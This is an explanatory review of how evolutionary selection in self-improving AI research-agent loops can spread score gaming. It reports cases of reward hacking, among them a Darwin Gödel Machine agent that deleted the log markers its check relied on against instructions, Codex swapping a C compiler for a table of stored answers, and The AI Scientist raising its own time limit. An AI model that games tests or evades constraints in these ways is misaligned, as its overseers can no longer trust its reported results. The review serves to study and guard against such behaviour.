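# Variation, selection and heredity in research-agent development loops

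## What a research-agent development loop is, and how the evolutionary argument applies

An AI research agent is a language model and surrounding code that together propose, run and refine experiments or programs against some metric. The surrounding code, called the scaffold (some authors write "harness"), controls how the agent searches, what it remembers and which tools it can use. Developers increasingly improve such agents in a loop, in which they produce many versions, score each one, keep the best and build the next versions from it. This process has variation, selection and heredity, the ingredients of evolution by natural selection. A trick that raises the score without improving the work could therefore spread from version to version without anyone intending it, because versions with the trick score better.

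How far the worry holds is an open question. Several groups have measured parts of the process, and some describe their own systems in terms borrowed from genetics, but the full comparison with biological evolution is mostly analysis, not established theory. The terms are unsettled too. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found researchers using the same loose terms ("self-refine", "self-play", "self-evolve") for very different ambitions. It is therefore better to start with a single well-documented system than with the labels.

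### One loop in detail: AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that their company, Weco AI, presented in September 2026. The system has two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop a research agent works on a single task. It receives an existing program and a metric, edits the program, runs it, looks at the score and edits again. Each attempt is a candidate. In symbols, the i-th candidate is

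x_i = a(x_<i, r_pub(x_<i))

which means that the agent a writes it with all earlier candidates and their visible scores, r_pub, in view. The agent continues until it has spent a fixed sum of money, which covers both the language model's tokens and the running of the programs. Then it submits one solution of its own choosing. AIDE₀, the agent at the start of the run, followed a greedy rule: the highest-scoring program so far became the parent of the next edit.

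The outer loop applies the same procedure one level up, with the agent's own code as the thing to improve. A separate agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, and rewrites the code of the incumbent, meaning the best version so far. AIDE² then runs the rewritten agent on a fixed set of tasks (machine-learning engineering, heuristic algorithms for combinatorial problems, and the engineering of agent scaffolds) and scores its solutions on data that it never saw. The grade is the average over tasks:

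g(a) = (1/T) · Σ r_priv(x̂_t)

Here T is the number of tasks, x̂_t is the solution the agent submitted for task t, and r_priv is the held-out score of that solution. If the grade beats the incumbent's, the rewritten agent becomes the new incumbent and the next rewrite starts from its code. Otherwise the old incumbent stays. A generation is one round of producing a candidate, scoring it, and keeping or discarding it. A lineage is a chain of candidates, each an edit of the one before.

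Some design details matter for the evolutionary reading. One score guides the agent while it works, and a different score decides whether it survives. Every version gets the same budget per task, so none can win by using a larger one. The outer loop may rewrite the agent's rule for choosing among its solutions, but the rule for choosing among agents is fixed. The language models are also fixed, with Gemini 3 Flash driving every inner-loop agent and Claude Opus 4.7 driving the rewriting, so only the scaffold can evolve in AIDE².

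The main run lasted 8 days and produced 99 proposed rewrites. The loop accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, developed by humans over two years, gets 0.749 on the same scale. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The accepted changes were ones a human engineer might try. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, spreads its effort over five drafting strategies instead of always editing the current best program, and it replaces the full history in its prompts with a short summary.

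The average gain per accepted rewrite is about 0.011, not far above the differences of 0.004 to 0.007 that Srikanth and colleagues attribute to noise, so one or two of the seven may have been accepted by luck. They acknowledge that a falsely accepted rewrite becomes the incumbent, and everything later descends from it. The overall improvement still looks real, because it carried over to four benchmarks that were not used for selection. On ALE-Bench, a collection of optimisation problems from programming contests, the mean score rose from 1,536 for AIDE₀ to 1,790 for AIDE₈₅, compared with 1,511 for the production agent. On FML-Bench, which uses realistic research codebases, it rose from 15.0% to 19.9%, level with the production agent's 19.6%. Srikanth and colleagues all work for Weco, which also built the production agent, so an outside replication would be useful.

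In the main run, Weco's production agent did all the rewriting, so the evolving agent did not edit itself, although the paper's title refers to recursive self-improvement. In evolutionary terms, the source of new variants stayed constant while the variants changed. In a separate experiment, the team used AIDE₄₇, the incumbent after 50 steps, as the editor and compared it with the production agent, running each three times for 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and the team considered the result inconclusive.

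### The conditions for evolution by selection

Darwin wrote about organisms, but his argument does not depend on them. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced it to three principles, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
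2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations (fitness is heritable).

Lewontin argued that a population will change while these principles hold. He stated that they specify no mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural, as long as offspring resemble their parents in fitness. Individuals also don't have to compete for scarce resources. Two bacterial strains with different division times satisfy the conditions even when they have more broth than they can use.

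One of Lewontin's examples shows how little evolution by natural selection requires. In experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues, bare RNA molecules copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme, and occasional copying errors produced mutants. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter only when the chemical was present. In a development loop, the scoring procedure acts as the environment, and a trait that raises scores on one test may not help on another.

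AIDE² appears to meet the conditions fairly well. The rewrites differ, their grades differ, only the best-graded agent gets descendants, and each descendant starts from its parent's code. The evidence is weakest for the third principle, heredity. Starting from the parent's code makes it likely that a descendant will perform like its parent, but Lewontin's condition is a measurable correlation, and Srikanth and colleagues do not compute one. The "population" is also very small, with a single incumbent at a time. Stricter formulations of the conditions add that copying must not itself push the trait in some direction. Unlike random mutation, a language model's edits are shaped by purpose and habit, so they can do this. If its edits tend to add a certain trick, the trick will become more common even when the loop keeps candidates at random. Change that arises in the copying or editing, rather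 than in the choice of what to keep, is called transmission bias. Because of it, the spread of a trick through a lineage is not enough to show selection.

Lewontin warned that ideas about natural selection among molecules, cells, populations and whole communities were widely accepted with almost no direct verification. It is easy to show that a system fits the three principles, but much harder to show that selection produced a given trait in it.

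### Bad methods without bad scientists

The closest precedent for applying the evolutionary argument to research comes from the study of human science. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue that poor statistical practice has persisted through decades of published corrections because it helps the people who use it to succeed. Research methods vary between laboratories, and those that lead to publications help their users get jobs, grants and students. The students take the methods to laboratories of their own, and researchers elsewhere imitate whoever is successful. Because journals prefer positive results, a method that yields many of them will spread whether or not the results are true. Small studies are cheap, for example, so a researcher can run many of them and report whichever effects happen to look significant. Nobody has to cheat, or even know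 that the method is poor. Smaldino and McElreath compare the process to the evolution of the giraffe's neck, which grew longer over the generations although no animal lengthened its own by stretching.

As evidence, Smaldino and McElreath reviewed about sixty years of work on statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. Methodologists had asked for higher power since 1962, but the review found no detectable increase. Smaldino and McElreath call this evidence persuasive but not conclusive, so they also built a simulation. In it, laboratories that never cheat still drift towards poorer methods when they are copied based on their output, and replication slows the decline but doesn't stop it. *Five Models of Science, Illustrating How Selection Shapes Methods*, a later paper by Smaldino, restates the argument and adds that fraud surely happens but is probably the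 exception. On this view, the damage comes mostly from well-meaning people who are judged by a crude measure of success.

The conclusion depends on the ways laboratories can succeed. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) modifies the framework so that laboratories can also spend effort on theory, which lets them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. In that model, high effort in the laboratory evolves again and false positives fall to a technical minimum, even without replication. Selection for output favours whatever raises output most easily, which can be honest work. The same should hold for agents, so a loop that selects on a score should favour gaming only where gaming raises the score more easily than real improvement does.

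### Who plays which part

The evolutionary argument applies to development loops if we replace publications with scores, laboratories with candidates, and students with the next versions. It applies at more than one level, because a loop such as AIDE² selects among programs and also among the agents that write them, and the companies that train language models select among models. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between changes to the scaffold, which are typically faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the underlying model, which are slower and more stable.

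| Candidate | What varies | What is kept | What is inherited | How long a generation lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A task solution (inner loop) | The program: its method, settings and bug fixes | The program with the best visible score, in a greedy search like that of AIDE₀ | The parent program's code, plus the record of earlier attempts in the prompt | Minutes (rough estimate) |
| An agent's scaffold (outer loop) | Search rule, prompts, memory, handling of errors | In AIDE², the version with the best held-out grade | The incumbent's whole code | In AIDE², about two hours per proposal and a little over a day per accepted rewrite |
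| A trained model | Weights, training data, training tasks | The version that developers choose to release or to train further | The weights, where training continues from them; otherwise data and training recipes | No measured figure; probably weeks to months |

The last column matters because selection works per generation. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that, for AI in general, the important factor is the number of generations, not absolute time. The estimate for task solutions comes from the limits Weco set in its external tests, which were 200 steps or 12 hours on one benchmark and 500 steps or 24 hours on another. A run that used up both limits would average three to four minutes per step. Most runs stopped because they ran out of money, so this estimate gives only an order of magnitude. The figure for scaffolds is 8 days divided by 99 proposals.

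Models do not evolve inside AIDE² because the designers held them constant. The table's third row therefore describes a slower process outside the loop, in which people do much of the selecting.

When levels of selection are nested, selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which hereditary particles compete inside the cell. The mutant particles outcompete the others, but moulds that carry only mutant particles die. AIDE² has a similar structure. While an agent works on a task, a program that games the visible score has an advantage over its rivals, but an agent that submits such programs gets a poor held-out grade and leaves no descendants. Selection among solutions can thus favour gaming while selection among agents works against it, and the rate of gaming on a separate set of tasks did fall in the AIDE² run.

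### Gaming and the gaming gap

Gaming means raising a score without the improvement the score is meant to measure. Most of the literature calls this "reward hacking" or "objective hacking". Srikanth and colleagues define it almost the same way, as a rise in measured performance that happens because the agent optimises an imperfect proxy, without a matching improvement in the intended objective.

Since nobody can observe the intended objective directly, researchers usually compare two scores. The gaming gap is

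gaming gap = visible score − held-out score

with both on the same scale. If a program passes 90% of the tests that the agent can see and 75% of comparable tests that it cannot see, the gap is 15 percentage points. The held-out score is only a better measure of what was wanted, not a perfect one, and an exploit that fools both sets of tests leaves no gap at all. A gap can also appear where nobody would speak of gaming, because three rather different things produce it.

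A deliberate exploit targets the measurement or the rules. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a borderline case from The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that takes machine-learning research from idea to manuscript. The system edited its own execution script to change the time limit on its experiments, which evaded a constraint without directly inflating a score but is the same kind of move. "Deliberate" here can only mean that the code or the agent's written reasoning is aimed at the test, regardless of whether language models have intentions. Editing the evaluation is not in itself gaming. AIDE₈₅ contains a patch that repaired a scoring script, which used to crash on every test case whenever a single case failed.

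An agent can produce an unintended shortcut without referring to the test. KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), times each kernel in isolation on a fixed input. A kernel can be fast on that input but slow down or crash inside a real model. In that case, the agent has optimized the measured speed, which doesn't capture how the kernel performs in real use. This kind of shortcut is the closest equivalent to the small, cheap study in the 2016 argument.

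Selection alone can cause overfitting to noise. Suppose an agent tries 100 programs of equal quality, and each score contains some normally distributed random error. The highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above that program's true quality. This advantage will vanish on fresh data because it came from picking the maximum.

Lucky scores, exploits, shortcuts and overfitting look alike in a single gap measurement, but they differ in whether the next version inherits them. A lucky score is not inherited, because the luck came from the measurement rather than the code. An exploit or a shortcut is in the code, so every descendant inherits it unless an edit removes it. Overfitting can also be inherited if the visible tests stay the same from round to round, because code tuned to their quirks keeps its advantage when copied. Only heritable traits can build up over generations,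 so a small gap that grows along a lineage is stronger evidence for the evolutionary worry than a large gap in one round.

Whether a score counts as held-out depends on the loop. In AIDE², the grade g is hidden from the agent that works on the tasks, but the outer-loop agent reads it before each rewrite. For the outer loop, the external benchmarks therefore serve as the held-out score. Srikanth and colleagues accept that the grades alone cannot establish generalisation beyond the selection tasks. The score visible to the task agent differed from g on which rewrites were better often enough to matter. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the outer loop rejected had beaten the incumbent on that visible score, so a loop that selected on it would have preferred them. Nobody has determined how many of these cases were shortcuts and how many were noise.

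### Who has made the comparison already

Parts of the mapping come from the builders of such systems. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) go furthest, in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. Their coding agents rewrite their own source code. The paper calls this code the genotype and the results of running an agent on tasks its phenotype. It distinguishes "clonal mutation", an edit based on one failed attempt, from "cross-lineage hybridization", in which an agent studies how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. "Hybridization" is a loose term here, because no code passes between the agents. The agent being revised works out what the other did better and writes its own version.

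Liu and colleagues also give the analogy a mathematical form. An agent is a string of L positions, each right or wrong, and a task requires k particular positions to be right. With d positions wrong, the chance of solving a random task is

P(success) = ((L − d)/L)^k

so an agent with 20 wrong positions out of 100 solves about half of the tasks that need three. The model serves its purpose, which is to compare ways of editing. But in it an agent succeeds only when every required position is truly correct, and no position exists that would raise the score in any other way. Gaming cannot occur in this model, by construction.

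Other builders use evolutionary language more lightly. Srikanth and colleagues write that they chose varied tasks to create "evolutionary pressure" towards general mechanisms and away from task-specific tricks, which is a claim about what selection will favour. *Organon* (2026) uses the terms fitness, parents, lineages and niches to describe an agent that manages a search over programs. In all these papers, evolution is a method for getting better agents. The possibility that the same process might produce gaming gets much less attention, although Srikanth and colleagues raise it and test for it.

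Hendrycks applies the conditions for natural selection, which he gives as variation, retention and differential fitness, to AI systems in general. He argues that competition between companies and between militaries will select for selfish and deceptive systems. Research methods play no special part in his argument.

No published work appears to apply Smaldino and McElreath's argument directly to research agents, though a search cannot prove that none exists. Two papers come close. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) warns about post-hoc selection, in which a system runs many variants and reports the most favourable. It holds that the danger is greater than in human research because an AI system can try many candidates quickly. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* makes a similar complaint about data analysis, where agents speed up the production of plausible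 analyses "optimized for publishable positives". Both papers describe selection among results, but the 2016 argument also requires that the method behind a favourable result be copied into whatever does the next piece of research. The role table, the use of opposed levels of selection and the division of the gaming gap by what is heritable are also inferences from the sources, not findings in them.

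## Variation: how candidates come to differ and where gaming first appears

Selection can only spread a trick that some candidate already has. New candidates in a development loop can differ from their parents in their prompts, scaffold code, random seeds or hyperparameters (numerical settings such as a learning rate or a time limit). A single edit often changes several of these, but the four differ in whether the next version inherits the change and in the kind of gaming they can introduce.

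### Prompts, code, seeds and settings

A prompt is text stored in the scaffold, so descendants inherit it word for word until an edit changes it. AIDE₈₅, for example, adds a fixed reminder to every request for code that a hidden data split decides the score and that robust approaches are preferable. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that this and similar safeguards may explain why gaming fell in their run, but they did not test the safeguards separately.

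Prompts against gaming do not work reliably. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests "retrospection", a prompt in which the model reviews its past edits and scores and judges whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. If the model answers yes, the warning is added to later prompts. On KernelBench, the team counted a run as gaming when a kernel became faster only in isolation. This happened in 78.5% of cases without retrospection and 61.5% with a 15% chance of retrospection after each step. But the figure was 81.6% with a 10% chance and 79.9% with a 20% chance. No obvious mechanism would make retrospection work at 15% but fail at 10% and 20%, so some of the improvement may be noise. On the contest problems of ALE-Bench, retrospection after every gain in the visible score was associated with more gaming, 64.8% compared with 44.1%.

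Changes to the scaffold's code are also heritable, and they can make deeper changes to how the agent works. The clearest examples come from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which coding agents rewrite their own source code. In one run on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages, the edits behind the best agent included a routine that makes up to three attempts at a task. It runs the available tests after each attempt, shows the model the results before the next one, and prefers the attempt with the best results. This is sensible engineering, but it also puts a small selection loop inside the agent, and every descendant inherits that loop. If the tests are weak, the loop will favour whichever attempt happens to suit them. A code edit can also alter the scoring system, which is the most direct route to gaming.

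Random seeds need more care, because chance enters a loop at two points. The first is when a language model writes the candidate. The model samples its text, so two runs from the same start produce different programs. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports eight runs on one task with the same initial state and model, whose best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. The gaps stayed wide after considerable extra computation, apparently because some runs kept refining a less promising approach. This luck is heritable, because a run that happens to find a good approach has it in the code, and later candidates build on it.

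Chance also affects the candidate's score. A training program may get favourable initial weights or a favourable order of examples, which raises its score although its method is no better. Such luck is heritable only if the random seed is set in the program's code and the loop keeps that line. A copy can then reproduce the lucky score on the same visible data, but the advantage will mostly disappear on fresh data.

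Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026), in which agents experiment with training a small language model on a single GPU, is open to this kind of gaming in principle. Zhao and colleagues describe its search rule as following one chain of edits and keeping the candidate with the best visible score so far. Such a rule treats a new seed like any other edit. It is unconfirmed whether any published run has kept a seed in this way.

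AIDE² produced an ineffective defence against lucky scores. AIDE₈₅ penalises each candidate according to its distance from the median of the top candidates, which should count against a one-off high score, but the penalty does not change the order of the candidates. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over their external test runs, it had never affected which candidate the agent chose.

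Hyperparameters are numbers in the code, so descendants inherit them. The loop chose several of AIDE₈₅'s, such as the 15% in its rule to add recent error messages to prompts only when at least 15% of candidates have bugs. Changing a single setting can be enough to game a test. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a kernel that uses lower numerical precision, which can make it faster, and that may still pass a correctness check that tolerates small errors. A milder kind of gaming occurs when the search adjusts a number until it fits the peculiarities of the visible tests, although no single adjustment looks like an exploit.

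### Edits by a model that can read the score

In most of these loops, a language model writes the edits. AIDE, the research agent from which AIDE₀ derives, uses the model in three ways. *Draft* starts a new approach to the task, *debug* repairs a candidate that crashed or contains a bug, and *improve* refines a promising one. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the sequence with a toxic-comment classification task. The agent drafts a plan to retrain a whole model, fixes a bug when the code fails, then looks at the results and goes on to improve the solution.

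The *draft* operation founds a new lineage, *improve* extends an existing one, and *debug* rescues candidates that would otherwise have no score and so no chance of descendants. Gaming seems most likely to enter through *improve*, since this operation is directly aimed at a higher score. It could also enter through *debug*, because the quickest way to remove an error is sometimes to delete the check that raised it.

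Variation in Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 simulation is much cruder. When a new laboratory copies its parent's methods, a trait changes with probability 0.01, by a small random amount. A change towards careless work is as likely as a change towards careful work, so any trend in the methods has to come from selection.

A language model, by contrast, changes something every time it copies a candidate, usually after seeing the results. In the DGM, each parent agent analyses the logs of its own benchmark evaluation, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The rewriting agent in AIDE² also works from earlier grades. A model with this information can aim its edits at the metric and reach exploits that small random changes almost never would. In one run, Zhao and colleagues found a lookup table in place of a C compiler. Such a table needs thousands of lines, which are of little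 use until most of them are there.

Edits can be aimed at the real goal as well as the score, because the model that makes them reads both the task description and the metric. Some of AIDE₈₅'s inherited changes, for example, guard against gaming. Directed edits are also inaccurate, and most of the rewrites in AIDE² failed to beat the incumbent. The model's habits could therefore favour gaming on one task and honest work on another, so their effect on the mix of candidates has to be measured.

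### A perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine

A well-documented case of an edit that gamed its score comes from the DGM and involves a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the agents. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of calling its tools. In one example, it reported that a set of tests had all passed, although it had run nothing.

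Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for agents without this fault. They ran each agent on three tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and averaged its scores. For each task, an agent earned one point if its log contained no imaginary tool use, and a second if it had also used tools in all its calls to the model.

To detect imaginary tool calls, the team had the scaffold write special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. The agents were told not to change the markers and could not see the checking functions while they rewrote themselves.

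The run lasted 150 iterations and produced two high-scoring agents. Agent 96 reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use and then tried remedies such as deleting imaginary calls from the output. Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. Its last modification had removed from the log the markers that the check relied on.

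Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking", though it is less clear whether the edit was aimed at the check. The new code replaces the markers with a structured record of each call, and its comment reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which looks like ordinary tidying. But the agent also broke an explicit instruction. The effect on the score was the same whether or not the edit was aimed at the check, and a loop that used that score would have selected agent 114 over the agent that had made real progress.

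Zhang and colleagues add that gaming occurred more often when they did not hide the checking functions. We would expect this from directed edits, since an agent that can read a test can write code to satisfy it. But the evidence is thin, because they describe one run with hidden functions and one agent that gamed them, and give neither a number of runs nor a rate for the comparison. The finding is better treated as an observation by experienced builders than as a measured effect.

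### Most of the failures look unintended

Agent 114 makes a memorable example, but exploits of this kind appear to be a small part of the total. SpecBench asks agents to write whole systems, such as a database, with visible tests for separate features and held-out tests that combine them. Zhao and colleagues sorted the resulting programs into four classes:

- genuine solutions
- feature-isolation failures, in which the features work separately but not together
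- edge-case gaps, in which the program fails on unusual inputs
- deliberate exploits, which pass the tests without doing the task

Deliberate exploits were rare, while feature-isolation failures and edge-case gaps were far more common. Weaker models produced more feature-isolation failures and fewer genuine solutions. The team assigned these classes from its own reading of the code, and a shortcut can be hard to distinguish from an exploit (agent 114 would be a difficult case). However, the difference in frequency is large enough that some misclassification would probably not reverse it.

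A typical feature-isolation failure comes from the SQL database task. SQL is a language for querying tables, with commands that can join two tables, group the rows or filter the groups. Agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each command. Each piece passed its own test, but the pieces shared no record of which columns existed, so a query that joined two tables and then grouped by a joined column failed. One such program, whose code doesn't refer to the tests, passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out tests, a gaming gap of 65 percentage points.

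Close human supervision does not remove such gaps. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision to pass a standard suite of more than 900 programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The standard suite checks only that valid programs give the right output, so nothing in the development process had rewarded rejecting invalid ones.

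If these results are typical, much of the variation that selection acts on is unintended. That makes development loops more like human science as the 2016 argument describes it, where poor methods spread even though nobody cheats. Searching the code or the model's written reasoning for suspicious intentions would also miss most of what a loop could amplify.

SpecBench's agents searched for programs with high visible scores, so the classes describe the programs the search selected, not the full range of what the models wrote. This weakens the inference, because selection may already have raised the share of exploits, isolated features or both. A count of all the candidates, including the rejected ones, would be better evidence.

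### How much the candidates differ

Selection also needs differences between candidates, and research agents vary less than the number of their attempts would suggest. Audran-Reiss and colleagues carried out the largest study, with 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. They looked at the first five drafts in each run and recorded which type of model the agent planned to train. As a measure of diversity they used Shannon entropy,

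H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of plans that use type i. The entropy is 0 if an agent always plans the same type and 2 if it spreads its plans evenly over four types.

The variety of drafts depended on both the scaffold and the language model. With o3 as the language model, two types of model made up 70% of AIDE's drafts, while four types made up 68% of another greedy scaffold's drafts. Agents using the better-performing language models planned an average of 3.5 different types in five drafts, compared with 2.8 for the others. Agents with more diverse plans also won more medals, but this correlation could simply mean that good language models are both more capable and more varied.

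The team therefore ran an experiment with prompts that asked for similar ideas. The share of tasks on which an agent used at most two types rose from 40% to 70%, and the medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with one scaffold and 8.4 with the other. About half of the decline came from two tasks on which the less diverse agents kept trying to use T5, a model they could not get to run in time. Diversity helped at least partly by making agents less dependent on plans they could not carry out. The experiment used DeepSeek R1, and Audran-Reiss and colleagues think the choice of ideas might matter more as models get better at programming. Diversity would then help agents explore the possible solutions efficiently, rather than protect them against unworkable plans.

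Later evidence is mixed. In *FML-bench* (2025), the more diverse agents tended to do better when the language model was the same. *FML-bench* (2026), a larger comparison of six agents on 18 tasks, found no significant association between the diversity of solutions and final performance. Early convergence speed and a consistent direction of exploration did matter. Greedy search tended to do better where improvements were plentiful, and broader search where they were scarce. Six agents is a small sample, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that more variety always helps.

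Studies agree more that the variety is limited. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents gave their methods different names but kept proposing small variations of one approach to each task. For example, all four of their methods for continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing old skills) combined the same kind of small add-on module with the same kind of penalty on changing important weights. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with human papers in the same areas and found that the AI ideas had 7.5% less breadth (0.554, compared with 0.599 for the human papers). Using several language models or scaffolds would not help much, because their ideas overlapped. The breadth between different models was 0.570, only slightly higher than for AI ideas overall.

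Diversity also did not recover as runs went on. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) followed ten runs in which agents proposed training methods to correct unwanted behaviour in language models. Diversity stayed near half of its maximum and fell slightly, and the score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. The search rule can reduce diversity further. Srikanth and colleagues plotted a run of AIDE₀ on a contest problem and found that nearly all of its solutions descended from a single draft.

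These studies concern performance, so they don't show whether variety raises or lowers gaming. It could do either, because a wider range of candidates contains more genuine solutions and probably more exploits. The drawback of a narrow range is easier to predict, because the candidates can all share a flaw. If every candidate for the SQL task treats the commands as separate pieces, even a loop that selects on held-out scores cannot remove that flaw until an edit produces a candidate without it.

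## Selection inside a run: which candidates are kept

During a run, a development loop selects the candidate that the next edit will start from, and at the end it selects the one to submit. Both choices usually depend on the visible score. Selection rules differ in how strictly they follow that score, and so in how easily a candidate that games the score can displace the others.

### Greedy search and the single chain

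AIDE arranges its candidates in a tree, where each node is a complete program and its children are edited versions of it. Apart from new drafts and repairs of broken programs, the rule is:

1. Take the candidate with the highest visible score in the tree.
2. Have the language model edit it.
3. Score the result and add it to the tree.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then submit the highest scorer.

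According to Zhao and colleagues, the model sees the path from the root of the tree to the chosen node, but none of the other branches.

Karpathy's autoresearch keeps a single chain instead of a tree. An edit replaces the incumbent if its visible score is better, and otherwise the loop drops it. AIDE also edits the top scorer, so the two rules select for nearly the same thing. The main difference is that AIDE can start over with a new draft.

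Under either rule, a gamed candidate takes over as soon as it has the highest score, even by one point. The candidates it overtakes stop receiving edits, so they have little chance of catching up. Perfect scores make this worse because nothing can beat them. Zhao and colleagues found that every model they tested could reach the top of the visible scale or come very close. Under autoresearch's rule, the first program to get a perfect score keeps its place even if a sounder program appears later.

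Greedy rules remain attractive because they often work. In the 2026 edition of *FML-bench*, a simple greedy hill-climber came close to the best tree-search agent, and both were well ahead of the other agents. An agent that the team built afterwards, which switched to a broader search when progress stalled, did better than all six of these agents.

### A compiler and a table of answers

SpecBench shows what greedy selection can do when the visible tests are incomplete. It has 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests of single features. The held-out suite has an average of 93 tests, which combine the features.

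Zhao and colleagues designed the held-out tests to add no requirements beyond the specification, which states that the system must handle combined use. Every task comes with a reference solution that passes both suites. A program that meets the specification should therefore have no gaming gap.

One task is to write a C compiler, with 46 visible tests and 299 held-out ones. In one AIDE run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that handled about half of the visible tests. Later in the run, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and recorded their outputs. It then wrote a program that computes a short fingerprint of its input, looks it up in a table and emits code that prints the recorded output, so the program cannot compile anything that is not in the table.

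| Candidate | Length | Visible score | Held-out score | Gaming gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of stored answers | 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE's search worked as designed and kept the table, which had the highest visible score. The 44-point lead is far too large to be luck on 46 tests, so repeating the visible tests would not have helped. Running the held-out tests once would have reversed the ranking.

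The team chose this extreme case as an illustration. Across AIDE runs on the compiler task, the gap ranged from 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55. The runs with no gap produced programs that did not work at all, so a small gap does not by itself indicate quality. Across tasks, the worst gap was 21 points when the reference solution had under 10,000 lines and 100 points when it had over 25,000.

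### An archive with weighted chances

The DGM does not insist on the best candidate. It has an archive, to which it adds every new agent that runs and can still edit code, however low its score. It then draws the next parents from the archive at random, with unequal chances. Zhang and colleagues give the chance of choosing agent i as

s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(α_i − α_0)))

h_i = 1 / (1 + n_i)

p_i = s_i·h_i / Σ_j s_j·h_j

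where α_i is the agent's benchmark score between 0 and 1, and n_i is the number of its children that can still edit code. The team set λ to 10 and α_0 to 0.5. The term s_i rewards a high score, and h_i rewards agents with few children.

With these settings, s_i is 0.05 for an agent that solves 20% of its tasks, 0.5 for one that solves half and 0.98 for one that solves 90%. The rule gives weak agents low values but gives good and very good agents similar ones, which limits how much an agent with a good score can gain by gaming the tasks to raise it further.

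If the two C programs from SpecBench were the only members of such an archive, the table of answers would have a weight of 0.99 and the genuine compiler 0.57. The table would then have a 63% chance of being the next parent, compared with 100% under a greedy rule. This is only an illustration, since the DGM selects agents, not compilers.

Now suppose the table has one child, which inherits the trick and the score. The parent's weight falls by half, but the child enters the archive at full weight, and together they have a 72% chance of supplying the next parent. The penalty for having children applies to individual agents, so it cannot hold back a lineage whose members all share the trick. The archive still slows the takeover, and the genuine compiler has a 28% chance of being the next parent.

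As an exception to the formula, agents with a perfect score cannot become parents, presumably because the DGM plans each edit from a task that the parent failed. An exploit can therefore spread only if the agent using it scores below 100%. Agent 114, which got its perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on, would have been excluded as a parent if the same rule applied in that experiment. The rule covers only the choice of parents, so developers can still take a perfect scorer from the run.

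The weighted draw seems to produce better-performing agents than greedy choice. When Zhang and colleagues always used the best agent as the parent, the final score was 39.7% instead of 50.0% on SWE-bench and 30.0% instead of 38.0% on Polyglot. Without an archive, when each edit started from the latest working agent, the scores were 23.0% and 14.0%. The best SWE-bench agent also descends from two versions that scored lower than their parents, which a greedy rule would have abandoned. However, a SWE-bench run costs about $22,000, and the only repeated runs reported are of the full DGM on Polyglot. None of these comparisons measured gaming.

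Another way to soften selection is to use only the candidates' ranks. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that draws parents with a weight of (N − r + 1)^5, where N is the number of candidates and r is the candidate's rank. With ten candidates, the best has a 45% chance of being drawn and the second best 27%. The size of the lead makes no difference, so the table of answers would be no more likely to be drawn with its 44-point lead than with a one-point lead.

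### Judging an agent by its descendants

All these rules rate a candidate by its own score. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score predicts only weakly how good its descendants will become. They therefore rate each agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

rating(a) = tests passed in the clade of a / tests run in the clade of a

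An agent with a modest score can get a high rating if its descendants do well.

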